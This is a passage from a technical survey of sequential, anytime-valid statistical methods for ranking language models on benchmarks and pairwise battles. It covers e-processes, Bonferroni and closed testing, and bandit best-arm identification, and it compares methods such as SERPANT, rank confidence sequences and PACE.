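3. Suppose the gambler stops betting when the wealth first reaches 20, or after n items if it hasn't reached 20 by then. Stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on, so the expected final wealth is still at most one.
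4. Let P be the probability of reaching 20 within n items. Wealth is never negative, so these cases alone contribute at least 20 × P to the expected final wealth. Therefore 20 × P is at most one, and P is at most 5%.
5. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%.

The same argument gives a threshold of 1/α for any error level α. Because the limit covers the whole evaluation, the evaluator can check after every item, stop at any point, or carry on after a disappointing result. A comparison stays certified even if the wealth later falls below 20.

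### How much to stake

The size of the stake affects how fast evidence builds up, but not the error rate. For right-or-wrong scores, the best constant stake is the gap between the systems divided by the share of items on which they disagree. In the first example of 500 items, A led by 2 points and the systems disagreed on 6% of items, so the best stake was a third. The final wealth would then have been 5.5, far below 20, so the result agrees with the ordinary tests, which found no significant difference.

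Staking too much is worse than staking too little. With a stake of one half, a win followed by a loss leaves the gambler with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original wealth. If the stake is more than about twice the best one, the gambler's wealth shrinks in the long run even though A is better.

Nobody knows the true gap in advance, so *Rank Confidence Sequences* averages the wealth of five gamblers who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. In a simulation of six systems with accuracies from 50% to 60%, this average certified 14.0 of the 15 true differences after 20,000 items, while a fixed stake of 25% certified only 7.0. Even the average may never certify a very small gap, because all five stakes can be too high. If two systems disagree on 17% of items, this happens when the gap is below about a quarter of a percentage point.

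### Why the next pair can depend on the results

The same bet works for pairwise battles. The null hypothesis is that A wins at most half its battles against B, and the gambler bets that A will win the next vote.

The operator can choose the next pair by any rule that uses only past results. Suppose A is no better than B, the gambler betting on A has six units, and the operator sends the next vote to A and B because A's lead looks promising. Nobody has cast that vote yet, so the bet is still fair at best. If the operator sends the vote to another pair, the gambler keeps the six units. Whichever pair the operator chooses, the gambler can't expect to have more than six units after the vote.

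An e-process for a direct comparison also works with rules such as LUCB because, unlike inverse-probability weighting, it doesn't need random sampling or a record of the sampling probabilities.

But the choice of pair must not depend on the current prompt. Suppose A beats B in 70% of battles on coding prompts and 30% on all others, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, so A wins exactly half the battles overall. If the operator pairs A with B only on coding prompts, the gambler will almost certainly pass any threshold, even though A is not better overall. The operator must either choose the pair before seeing the prompt or weight the votes, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do when they choose prompts. The same restriction applies to shared-item evaluations, because choosing items on which A is likely to do well would make the bets favourable.

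### The cost of many pairs

A leaderboard of 20 systems has 380 ordered pairs, so a Bonferroni correction multiplies the wealth threshold by 380, from 20 to 7,600.

The higher threshold requires far fewer extra votes than its size suggests. When A is better and the stake is suitable, wealth grows exponentially, so the number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold. That logarithm rises only from 3.0 to 8.9. The table shows roughly how many direct votes a gambler with the best stake needs on average.

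| A's true win rate against B | Votes to reach 20 | Votes to reach 7,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,000 | 44,700 |
| 55% | 600 | 1,780 |
| 60% | 150 | 440 |
| 70% | 36 | 109 |

Testing a single pair in both directions already requires a threshold of 40. Going from that pair to all 20 systems multiplies the votes needed by 2.4, compared with 2.6 for a planned test.

### SERPANT: ranking from battles

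Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, build a complete ranking procedure on this basis. Their method, SERPANT, works as follows:

1. Keep an e-process for every ordered pair of systems.
2. Use a tournament-like rule to choose the next battle from past results, with most effort on the systems that are hardest and most important to tell apart.
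3. Certify a pair when its e-process passes the Bonferroni threshold, and stop comparing those two systems.
4. Fill in further pairs by transitivity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, declare A better than C without a direct test.

The method limits the family-wise error rate at every moment, so an operator can stop collecting votes once the results are clear enough. Gu and colleagues also extend it to finding the top k systems. The method produces a partial order, in which some pairs can remain undecided, whereas the sorting method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues is designed to produce a complete order.

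Only the fourth step assumes preferences are consistent. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats E and E beats A, SERPANT would wrongly conclude that A beats E if it certified the first two results. An operator who suspects such cycles can skip the fourth step and keep the guarantee for the pairs with direct evidence.

Even without cycles, the certified order can differ from a Bradley–Terry leaderboard's order, because SERPANT's certificates concern direct battles and Bradley–Terry scores reflect results against all opponents. An operator should therefore not present the certificates as error bars for Bradley–Terry scores.

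Relying on direct battles also requires many votes on a large leaderboard. For 427 systems, the Bonferroni threshold is about 3.6 million, whose logarithm is 15.1. If Arena had spread its 9.2 million votes evenly, each pair would have had about 100, enough to certify a pair only if one system wins at least 77% of the time. A tournament can concentrate votes on the pairs that matter, but a leader with a 51% win rate against the runner-up would still need about 75,000 direct votes.

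### Averaging evidence from the same items

When every system answers the same items, the e-processes for different pairs are usually dependent. Suppose B and C are nearly identical, and the e-processes for A against B and A against C have both reached 5. Multiplying them would give 25, which passes the threshold of 20, but would count the same evidence twice.

An average of e-processes is itself an e-process, even when they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. The analyst must fix the weights in advance and average the current values. Averaging the highest past value of each e-process can break the guarantee on false positives.

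Averaging is also at least as powerful as a Bonferroni correction. If one of m gamblers reaches m × 20, the average of all m is at least 20, even if the others have lost everything. If several gamblers have done well, the average can reach 20 before any one of them reaches m × 20.

In *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, Hartog and Lei (2025) use such averages in closed testing, a general method that rejects a hypothesis only after rejecting every combination of hypotheses that includes it. They also give fast algorithms for special cases, including an e-process version of Holm's procedure.

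### Closed testing over orderings

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo reduce the number of combinations by testing whole orderings of the systems, with ties allowed. Three systems have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835. After each item, the method takes three steps:

1. Update the wealth of the gambler for each ordered pair.
2. For each remaining ordering, average the wealth for all the comparisons that would be false under it. Remove the ordering permanently if this average reaches 20.
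3. Report the comparisons on which all remaining orderings agree, and the ranks each system has in them.

The following example is a version of one in the paper, adapted to a 5% error level.

| Bet | Wealth |
|---|---|
| A is better than C | 120 |
| A is better than B | 84 |
| B is better than C | 10 |
| Each of the three opposite bets | 0 |

With six ordered pairs, a Bonferroni correction requires a wealth of 120, so it certifies only that A is better than C. To certify that A is also better than B, the ordering test must remove every ordering in which B ties with A or ranks above it.

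- If C is also level with A or above it, the average includes the 120 for A against C. It covers at most six bets, so it is at least 20.
- If the order is B, A, C, the false comparisons are A over B, C over A, and C over B. Their average is 84/3 = 28.
- If A and B are tied above C, B over A is false as well, and the average is 84/4 = 21.

All these orderings are removed, so the test certifies A as better than B. A is first in every remaining ordering, but the order of B and C varies, so both have a rank set of 2 to 3.

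Testing many orderings requires no further correction, because only one of them is true. Every comparison in the true ordering's average is false, so by Ville's inequality that average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. As long as the true ordering remains, any statement that all the remaining orderings agree on is true.

Twenty systems have about 2.7 × 10²¹ orderings, too many to list, so Khosravi and Huo use integer programming to check whether any remaining ordering contradicts a given comparison. On real data with 20 systems, this took about eight seconds for 100 looks. They also provide a faster shortcut that certifies at least as much as Bonferroni.

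Testing whole orderings helps modestly. In simulations with six systems, it certified about 7% more true differences than Bonferroni after 500 items and at most 3% more after 4,000. Lowering the threshold saves few items once wealth is growing exponentially, so choosing suitable stakes matters more.

### Results on shared-item leaderboards

Khosravi and Huo designed their method for a fixed benchmark that all systems answer in the same random order. The gambler can then account for how many items remain. Suppose A is eight items ahead of B with 100 left. If A is no better on the whole benchmark, B must beat A by at least eight items on those 100. The method adjusts the odds accordingly, so even an item on which the systems agree slightly increases the wealth of the gambler betting on A.

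They tested the method on the same six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks used for the ordinary rank sets, this time with all 395 systems as well as the top 20. The table shows the percentage of true differences certified halfway through and how much evaluation was needed to decide whether each system belongs in the top three.

| Benchmark | Items | Certified at halfway, top 20 systems | Certified at halfway, all 395 | Cost of top-three decisions for all 395, relative to a full run |
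|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% | 16.7% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% | 47.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% | 36.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% | 27.3% |

None of the runs in the table produced a false statement. In the simulation where ordinary rank sets were wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, these sets were wrong in 1.6%.

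The savings in the last column come from retiring systems. An operator can stop evaluating a system as soon as its top-three status is decided, and the gamblers betting on its comparisons then keep their current wealth. The operator can use any retirement rule based on the scores so far. In a simulation with 20 systems and 5,000 items, making all the top-three decisions took 22% of a full evaluation with retirement, compared with 84% when every system had to continue until the last decision.

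Evaluation of most of the 395 systems stopped early because they were so far from the top three. The 6.2% for MMLU still amounts to about 24 full runs of the benchmark. Deciding the same question for only the 20 best systems took 31% of the evaluations needed to test them all fully, or about six full runs, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which 20 to include. On the four smaller benchmarks, an average of between two and nine systems were still undecided at the end.

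A complete ranking requires much more evaluation. In the simulation with 20 systems, where neighbours in the ranking were about two points apart, it took 90% of a full evaluation.

Correlation between systems' scores helps, as it does in an ordinary paired test. For two systems 7.5 points apart, the median time to certification fell from 28% of a 4,000-item evaluation with independent scores to 9% with strongly correlated ones. The error guarantee doesn't depend on the correlation.

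The method requires a fixed list of systems. On a fixed benchmark, a retired system can return only after answering the items it missed. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) relaxes this restriction for a stream of new questions. Even when every system answered every question, the paper's tests needed 41–47% fewer questions than rank confidence sequences to identify the top five.

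### Related methods for other questions

A customer who only wants to know which systems could be the best doesn't need a full set of ranks. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) give a method for producing a set of candidates that contains the best ones at every moment with a chosen probability. They developed the method mainly for comparing forecasts, where new data arrive continually. Like Hartog and Lei's procedure, it relies on closed testing and does not use the logical links between pairs.

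*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with prediction noise instead. Every system runs the whole benchmark several times, and people can read the results after any complete run. The researchers divide the benchmark into blocks, such as separate conversations, and bet on each block in proportion to its number of items.

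These proportions matter when the systems have different strengths. Suppose B leads by 5 points on a block with 80% of the items, and A leads by 20 points on the other 20%. The systems are tied overall, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20. A gambler who bet equally on A in both blocks would profit on average, even though A is not better overall. Betting four times as much on the larger block removes this profit.

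On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method certified 41 of the 45 pairs among ten systems after two runs. The best competing method needed about three times as many runs. The result applies only to those questions, so it doesn't show which system would do better on new ones. It also requires the runs to be independent, which they may not be if a provider stores and reuses answers.

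Another option is a group-sequential design, which allows a few looks at the data on a fixed schedule. Pocock's version uses the same strict cutoff at every look, such as the 1.07% threshold for ten looks described earlier. In *Stop guessing when to stop testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues applied it to pairs of systems, adding items in batches of 100, and reported large savings. They did not correct for testing many pairs.

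Khosravi and Huo compared the Pocock design with their own method on the 20 simulated systems. With a similar amount of evaluation, the Pocock design decided for every system whether it was in the top three in 56% of runs, while their method did so in 99%. The Pocock design also made a false statement in 2.7% of runs. After a Bonferroni correction, it made all of these decisions in 3% of runs. Part of the difference between the methods arises because the Pocock design's z-test treats the benchmark as a sample from a larger pool, whereas their method uses the fact that the benchmark has a finite number of items.

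| Method | Data | What it can certify | When people can read it | Correction across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERPANT | Battles | Pairs, ranks and the top k | Any time | Bonferroni |
| Rank confidence sequences | Shared items | Pairs, ranks and the top k | Any time | Closed testing over orderings |
| Arnold and colleagues | Sequential forecasts | Which systems may be best | Any time | Closed testing over sets of systems |
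| Gao and colleagues | Repeated full runs | Pairs, ranks and the top k | After any full run | Holm's procedure for e-processes |
| Pocock design, as Arviv and colleagues used it | Shared items | Separate pairs | Scheduled looks | None |

### The price at a planned look

Using an e-process sacrifices some power if the results will be read only once, at a planned time. The best constant stake, chosen with hindsight, produces a wealth of about e^(z²/2), where z is the ordinary paired z-score, so a cutoff on wealth can be compared directly with a cutoff on z.

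| Comparisons covered | Cutoff for z, one planned look | Cutoff for z, any time | Items needed, relative to the planned look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one direction | 1.64 | 2.45 | 2.2 times |
| All pairs among 20 systems | 3.65 | 4.23 | 1.3 times |
| All pairs among 427 systems | 5.01 | 5.50 | 1.2 times |

The proportional increase is smaller on a large leaderboard, where the correction for many pairs already requires strong evidence. In practice the increase is somewhat larger than the table shows, because the gambler doesn't know the best stake. Averaging over five stakes raises the 20-system cutoff to at most about 4.6 if one of them is right. An evaluator who can stop early will often save enough data on pairs with large gaps to make up for the increase.

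The loss is clearest early in an evaluation. With all 395 systems and a quarter of the items, Holm's planned test certified more true differences than rank confidence sequences on all six benchmarks. The gap was only one percentage point on MMLU, but on TruthfulQA Holm's test certified 35% of the true differences, while rank confidence sequences certified 19%.

By halfway, rank confidence sequences were ahead of the planned tests on all six benchmarks. The comparison favored them, because once half the items are answered, the remaining error in a system's score on the whole benchmark is only 71% of what the planned tests assume, and the planned tests could have used the smaller figure too. In a simulation with an unlimited supply of questions, which avoids this problem, the planned tests did slightly better. After 2,000 questions, they certified 11.97 of 15 true differences among six systems,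 compared with 11.62 for the anytime method.

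## Whether a bandit's guarantee is a significance test

A bandit algorithm's fixed-confidence guarantee, which limits the probability that the algorithm stops with a wrong answer, is mathematically equivalent to a set of valid significance tests. E-processes are designed as significance tests, whereas bandit researchers prove how often an algorithm picks the wrong arm and rarely mention null hypotheses.

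### The argument

In the simplest case, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compare two systems, A and B, by running two e-processes, one against "A is no better than B" and one against "B is no better than A". They name a winner as soon as either reaches 20. If the systems differ, only one of the two null hypotheses is true, so only one can be wrongly rejected. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the probability of naming the worse system to at most 5%, without the usual correction for running two tests, which would raise the threshold to 40.

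With 20 systems, the argument has five steps:

1. A test at the 5% level rejects its null hypothesis with probability at most 5% under every distribution for which that hypothesis is true.
2. A bandit with a 5% fixed-confidence guarantee names a wrong system with probability at most 5% on every problem that has a single best system.
3. For each system, take the null hypothesis "this system is the best", and reject it when the bandit stops and names a different one.
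4. Rejecting a true hypothesis of this kind means that the bandit gave a wrong answer, which happens at most 5% of the time. The bandit is therefore a valid test of all 20 hypotheses.
5. Only one of the 20 hypotheses is true, so the probability of any false rejection is also at most 5%, with no correction for testing 20 of them.

The second step is the standard definition. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, require that the algorithm eventually stops and that

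$$P_\mu(\hat a \neq a^*) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ with a single best arm } a^*$$

Here μ is the list of true scores, â is the arm the algorithm names, and δ is the error level. This is a guarantee in the statistical sense because it must hold for every μ. It isn't enough for an algorithm to be usually right on typical leaderboards.

Conversely, anyone with an anytime-valid test of each hypothesis can sample until the tests have rejected all but one hypothesis, then name the corresponding system. That answer is wrong only if a test rejected the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most 5%.

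The fifth step removes the correction across hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs a smaller correction of its own. To reject "B is the best", the evaluator has to show that at least one of the 19 other systems beats B. If the evaluator averages the wealth of the 19 gamblers betting against B, a single successful gambler must reach 19 × 20 = 380. This is much lower than the threshold of 7,600 for certifying any of the 380 ordered pairs, and takes about a third fewer votes to reach.

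### Stopping rules that allow any sampling rule

Track-and-Stop uses likelihood-ratio tests to decide when to stop. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) calls the hypothesis in each test a "pseudo-hypothesis". It depends on which system is leading, whereas an ordinary null hypothesis is fixed before the data arrive.

*Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2019) removes the difficulty by fixing one hypothesis for each possible answer and testing them all in parallel. The paper shows that a wrong answer is possible only if the data at some point fit the estimated scores much better than the true scores. Limiting the probability of that event limits the error for all the hypotheses together, whatever the sampling rule.

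Their general threshold is too strict for practical use. For 20 systems and 10,000 evaluations at the 5% level, it is about 279 on a logarithmic scale where an e-process for one pair needs 3.0, so the leader would have to be almost 24 standard errors ahead. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (2017) has a threshold for normally distributed scores that grows only with the logarithm of the number of evaluations and also allows any sampling rule. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable constant exists and doesn't give its value, so an operator can't calculate the threshold.

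### Exact ties

The definition covers only problems with a single best system. If two systems tie for first place, a bandit with this guarantee will usually run forever. Garivier and Kaufmann therefore call the problem of finding the exact best arm "not really well-posed".

Kuang and Xia prove that any algorithm with an error rate of at most 5% on every problem without a tie stops at a tie with probability at most 10%. The proof replaces a tiny share of the tied problem's questions with ones that favour A. This makes A the single best system, so the algorithm names another one at most 5% of the time. The share can be so small that the algorithm would almost never see a replacement question, so the 5% limit must also hold at the tie. The same reasoning with questions that favour B shows that the algorithm names a system other than B at most 5% of the time at the tie. Any answer differs from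 A or from B, so the algorithm stops with an answer at most 10% of the time.

This is how a significance test should behave, since it ought to find no difference between tied systems. With two systems, a bandit with a 2.5% error level is an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. In practice, though, a planned test ends with "no significant difference", while the bandit keeps spending money unless the operator sets a budget. If the budget runs out before the bandit picks a winner, the operator reports that the question is undecided, and the error guarantee still holds.

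If the algorithm can accept any system within a chosen margin of the best, it can stop even at a tie, but the claim is weaker. With a margin of one point, naming A means that no system is more than a point better than A. B could still be slightly better, so the result doesn't show that A is better than B.

### One answer instead of an order

A bandit answers only the question that the operator chose. The table shows what different answers certify for 20 systems.

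| Answer | Certified comparisons, out of 190 | Rank sets | Gap that mainly determines the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best system | 19 | 1 for the winner, 2 to 20 for the rest | First and second place |
| The top five, in no order | 75 | 1 to 5 and 6 to 20 | Fifth and sixth place |
| Whether one chosen system is in the top five | None | 1 to 5 or 6 to 20 for that system | That system and the cutoff |
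| The complete order | 190 | One rank each | The closest neighbours |

The bandit's guarantee covers only which system is best, so if an operator publishes the other scores as a ranking, even second place has no guarantee. The weaker systems may also have had very few evaluations.

This limits what the test establishes, but the bandit is still a test. The same argument applies when an operator wants to identify the top five systems or order all of them, because the operator can treat each possible answer as a rival hypothesis. *Rank Confidence Sequences* does this with complete orderings and reports whatever is common to all the orderings it hasn't rejected. The operator therefore gets partial results if the evaluation ends early, but this approach needs more samples than answering one narrow question.

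### No default and no effect size

*A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (Yang, Ramdas and colleagues, 2017) discusses how significance tests and standard bandits differ in purpose. A company testing new versions of a web page would rather miss a small improvement than adopt a useless change, because switching from the current version costs money. A significance test can reflect this preference by making "no improvement" the null hypothesis, but a standard bandit treats all arms alike.

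They therefore give the bandit a control arm and a null hypothesis that no alternative beats the control by more than a margin ε. Their version of LUCB recommends an alternative only when its lower confidence limit is more than ε above the control's upper limit. It also computes a p-value, which is the smallest error level at which the intervals would separate by that margin. The intervals are valid at all times, so the p-value is too. A team could run the same test before replacing its current language model.

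A bandit's guarantee also doesn't establish how much better the winner is, and neither does a plain p-value. An algorithm such as LUCB stops as soon as the leader's interval lies entirely above its rival's, so the smallest lead consistent with the intervals is then barely above zero. The observed lead is larger, but early stopping tends to exaggerate it. An operator who wants to claim a lead of at least two points should test for that margin and keep sampling until the test succeeds.

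### Sampling rules without a guarantee

Many popular sampling rules have no fixed-confidence guarantee. Thompson sampling is designed to earn high rewards, and TrueSkill is designed to choose informative matches. Neither comes with a stopping rule that limits the probability of error.

Zouhar and colleagues propose a bandit method for translation contests, and the 2026 WMT contest used dynamic sampling for its live human evaluation. One version of the method chooses each system with probability proportional to one over its current rank, so the leader is twice as likely to be chosen as the runner-up. The researchers replayed 37 past evaluation campaigns and measured agreement with the full ranking, counting mistakes near the top more heavily. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.924 with equal sampling and 0.951 with the new rule.

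They also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the budget grows without limit, because every system always has at least a minimum chance of being selected. Neither result bounds the chance of picking the wrong winner in a contest with a fixed budget.

An operator can keep such a sampling rule and get the guarantee from a separate measure of evidence. Suppose every system takes the items in the same random order, and the operator runs an e-process with fixed stakes for each pair. Once A and B have both answered the first n items, the wealth from betting on A depends only on their scores on those items. The sampling rule affects only how large n becomes. Ville's inequality covers every n at once, so the test is valid even though the rule wasn't designed for testing. Putting the hardest items first, which Zouhar and colleagues also tried, would break this argument because the early items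 would no longer represent the whole test.

The same applies to battles, where TrueSkill or Thompson sampling could choose the pairs. Choosing pairs poorly wastes votes but doesn't raise the error rate.

### How many evaluations the guarantee needs

Garivier and Kaufmann proved in 2016 that every algorithm with a fixed-confidence guarantee needs on average at least

$$E[\tau] \ge T^*(\mu)\;\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta)$$

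evaluations. The second factor depends only on the error level. It is 2.65 for δ = 5% and approaches ln(1/δ) for small δ. The first factor measures how hard the problem is. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², it lies between S and 2S, where

$$S = \sum_a \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_a^2}$$

and Δ is each system's distance from the best score. For the best system itself, Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

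The proof is an argument about testing. It compares the original problem with a second one in which B's true score is just above A's and everything else is the same. The algorithm must name A at least 95% of the time in the original problem and at most 5% of the time in the second. It therefore needs enough data to tell the two problems apart, and each evaluation provides only limited evidence on average.

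The next table applies the bound to the earlier example of five systems with true scores of 84, 81, 80, 77 and 70, assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 per item. It also shows what happens if B's score is 82.5, which halves A's lead.

| Permitted error | Fewest evaluations, A leads by 3 points | Fewest evaluations, A leads by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,700 | 15,900 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 27,000 |
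| 0.1% | 12,300 | 41,300 |

Making the guarantee 50 times stricter adds fewer evaluations than halving the lead does. If A and B were the only systems, the bound for a three-point lead at the 5% level would be 3,800 evaluations, so the other three systems add only about 900.

These figures assume that the systems' scores are independent. When the systems answer the same questions, an algorithm that uses paired differences can do better than this bound.

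### PACE: candidate sets as hypotheses

Kuang and Xia base their method, PACE, on the argument about rival hypotheses. To find the top five of 15 systems, PACE starts with all 3,003 possible sets of five and gives each an e-process. It removes a set when the evidence against it reaches 20. If the true set is unique, PACE can give a wrong answer only by removing that set, so the threshold can stay at 20 however many sets there are.

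The version that chooses which systems to query works as follows:

1. For each remaining set, find where the average scores so far contradict it, and prepare a bet that the contradiction will continue.
2. Compare the current top five with each remaining set, and select every system that is in one but not the other.
3. Give the next question only to the selected systems. On question t, give it to all systems instead with probability 1/√t.
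4. Update the evidence, remove any set whose e-process has reached 20, and stop when one set remains.

Suppose we want to find the top two of A, B and C, whose averages so far are 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49. The set {A, C} is wrong if B is better than C, so the next bet against it is that B will outscore C. This focuses the evidence on one comparison, whereas *Rank Confidence Sequences* averages over many pairs, most of which may be uninformative.

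Kuang and Xia tested the method on 15 systems spread evenly across the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the average number of queries needed to find the top five on GSM8K, where a query means one system answering one question.

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| PACE | 1,576 |
| Rank confidence sequences, with retirement | 2,451 |
| VRR, a bandit racing algorithm | about 14,300 |
| BRR, a bandit racing algorithm | about 19,000 |
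| All 15 systems on all 1,319 questions | 19,785 |

PACE used 36–38% fewer queries than rank confidence sequences on all six benchmarks. GSM8K was the only benchmark on which the two racing algorithms finished every run within the limit of 100,000 questions.

Much of PACE's advantage over standard bandits comes from pairing. In a simulation with 12 systems, PACE's average fell from 5,659 queries to 1,616 when the correlation used to generate the scores was raised from 0 to 0.9. The query counts of four bandit algorithms, including two variants of LUCB, hardly changed because these algorithms don't compare systems question by question.

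The comparison with rank confidence sequences is less straightforward, since that method also ranks every system. Part of the difference comes from how the gamblers set their stakes. Among the 20 best systems on MMLU, fifth place leads sixth by only six questions out of 14,042. Rank confidence sequences found the top five there in one of 100 runs with their default stakes, and in 83 with PACE's rule for setting stakes. PACE gave an answer in all 100 runs, and one was wrong.

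Such a test is unnecessary for an operator who cares only about the questions in the benchmark, because one complete run would settle the order exactly. In that experiment, PACE needed an average of 2.14 million questions on HellaSwag, where fifth place also leads by six questions. This is equivalent to running the 10,042-question benchmark 213 times. The experiment drew questions with replacement, as if from an unlimited supply.

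Asking whether one particular system is in the top three can avoid the difficult comparison between third and fourth place. When Kuang and Xia reduced the gap between those places from 10 points to 0.5 in another simulation, the number of queries needed to find the top three rose from 1,170 to 182,667. Deciding whether the first- or tenth-placed system belonged in the top three took only 400–500 queries, whatever the gap. A developer who wants to know whether one system qualifies therefore doesn't need to identify the whole top three.

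PACE tracks every candidate set separately, so it isn't yet practical for a large leaderboard. Arena's 427 systems, for example, have about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible top tens.

### Sorting with an error budget

The sorting method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues produces a complete order from many separate pairwise tests. By the argument about rival hypotheses, no correction is needed within each pair. The null hypotheses for different pairs can be true together, however, so the method still needs an error budget across pairs. If the error levels of all pairs that the sorting algorithm might compare add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the final order matches the one the algorithm would produce from the true pairwise winners.

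The method divides this budget unevenly. It allows a higher error level for pairs that need many votes to resolve and for pairs that are nearly tied, since swapping two similar systems does little harm to the ranking. It estimates both properties from a small pilot sample. A bad estimate wastes votes but doesn't affect the guarantee, because the method sets each error level before the test begins. Still, close neighbours, whose order is hardest to judge, get the weakest protection against being ranked in the wrong order.

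The next table gives the results of the quicksort version. Agreement is the average share of human votes that match the order of the two systems in the ranking, and a random order would score 50%.

| Data | Systems | Votes used, equal error levels | Votes used, uneven error levels | Agreement, uneven levels | Agreement, Bradley–Terry on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 15.0% | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
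| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 29.7% | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 11.5% | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

These savings don't come with a 5% guarantee for the whole ranking, because the experiments applied the 5% error level to each comparison separately. The 46 LMArena systems form 1,035 pairs. Dividing a 5% error level equally among them would raise the threshold from 20 to 20,700, and each comparison would need about 3.3 times as many votes.

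Even the individual comparisons were wrong more than 5% of the time on two of the data sets. In a separate test of pairs, the method identified the right winner in 92% of cases on LMArena, 86% on Preference Proxy Evaluations and 97% on UltraFeedback. This is probably because many pairs ran out of recorded votes before either e-process reached its threshold. Preference Proxy Evaluations has fewer than 100 votes per pair.

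### Low regret or precise inference

Some operators want to rank systems and also satisfy users. Regret measures what they lose by not always using the best system. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) points out that zero regret requires choosing the best system every time, which reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose a company splits 100,000 customer requests between system A, which solves 80%, and system B, which solves 77%. The table shows how many extra requests fail because some go to B, and how precisely the company can estimate A's lead. For simplicity, the calculations use a fixed random split.

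| Share sent to B | Extra failures | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.26 points |
| 5% | 150 | 0.6 points |
| 1% | 30 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1% | 3 | 4.2 points |

When B's share is small, the extra failures are proportional to the number of requests B gets, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to that number. Halving the standard error therefore causes four times as many extra failures. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) credits Simchi-Levi and Wang (2024) with the first rigorous results on this trade-off.

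In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) look for Pareto optimal algorithms when each choice combines several arms. An algorithm is Pareto optimal if no other algorithm has both lower regret and more accurate estimates of the gaps between arms. The possible trade-offs are better when the algorithm sees a separate result for each arm instead of only a combined result, mainly because the estimates are more accurate.

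Moderately precise estimates can add little to regret. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a threshold width above which confidence intervals add almost nothing to an algorithm's worst-case regret, and below which they require extra exploration. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) modifies a standard algorithm, EXP3, so that ordinary inference becomes valid, and proves that regret rises by only logarithmic factors. EXP3's worst-case limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which already allows for a fair amount of exploration.

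An operator who only wants a ranking has no reason to make this trade-off, because a poor answer during testing harms nobody. The trade-off matters for a site such as Arena, which shows its best systems more often to benefit its visitors and so collects less data on the rest.

### Bandits that control false discoveries

Sometimes the aim is to find every system above a known standard, such as 80% accuracy, instead of the single best one. Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, give an algorithm for this that limits either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate at every moment.

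The algorithm always samples the arm with the highest upper confidence limit among those it hasn't yet declared good. After each result, it applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to p-values that are valid at any time. To guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 5%, it runs the procedure at a level of about 0.12%, which allows for the dependence that adaptive sampling creates.

Adaptive sampling helps even if all the good arms are equally good. Once the algorithm has classified an arm as good, it can use the remaining evaluations on the others. If 10 of 1,000 arms are above the standard, equal sampling needs roughly 4.6 times as many evaluations as adaptive sampling to find most of them, ignoring constant factors in the theory. But the algorithm can never confirm that it has found them all, because another arm could be above the standard by an arbitrarily small amount.

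With e-processes, the correction is simpler. The e-BH procedure declares k discoveries if the k largest of m e-values are all at least m/(0.05k). Ramdas and colleagues explain that this keeps the false discovery rate to 5% at any stopping time, even when adaptive sampling makes the e-processes depend on one another. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) proves that the procedure works with any sampling rule. For the 380 ordered pairs among 20 systems, certifying 100 comparisons requires each e-value to reach 76, instead of 7,600 under Bonferroni. As with any false discovery rate guarantee, the errors may be concentrated among closely ranked systems.

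Yang and colleagues extend false discovery control to a long series of separate bandits, such as a company's tests of one web page after another. Their method starts with an error allowance, uses part of it on each experiment, and adds to it after each discovery. The error level of each experiment therefore depends on earlier results, which would invalidate some standard proofs. They prove that a slightly modified false discovery rate, the expected number of false discoveries divided by one plus the expected total number of discoveries, stays below the chosen limit.

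In the simulations, 60% of the experiments had no real improvement. Testing every experiment at the same error level failed to control false discoveries, while a Bonferroni-style correction made hardly any discoveries. The budget method controlled false discoveries and still found many of the real improvements. Replacing equal sampling with a bandit also greatly reduced the number of observations. This included a test based on readers' ratings of captions from 30 *New Yorker* cartoon contests, where the best captions were often only about one percentage point apart.

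## When systems arrive late and voters change

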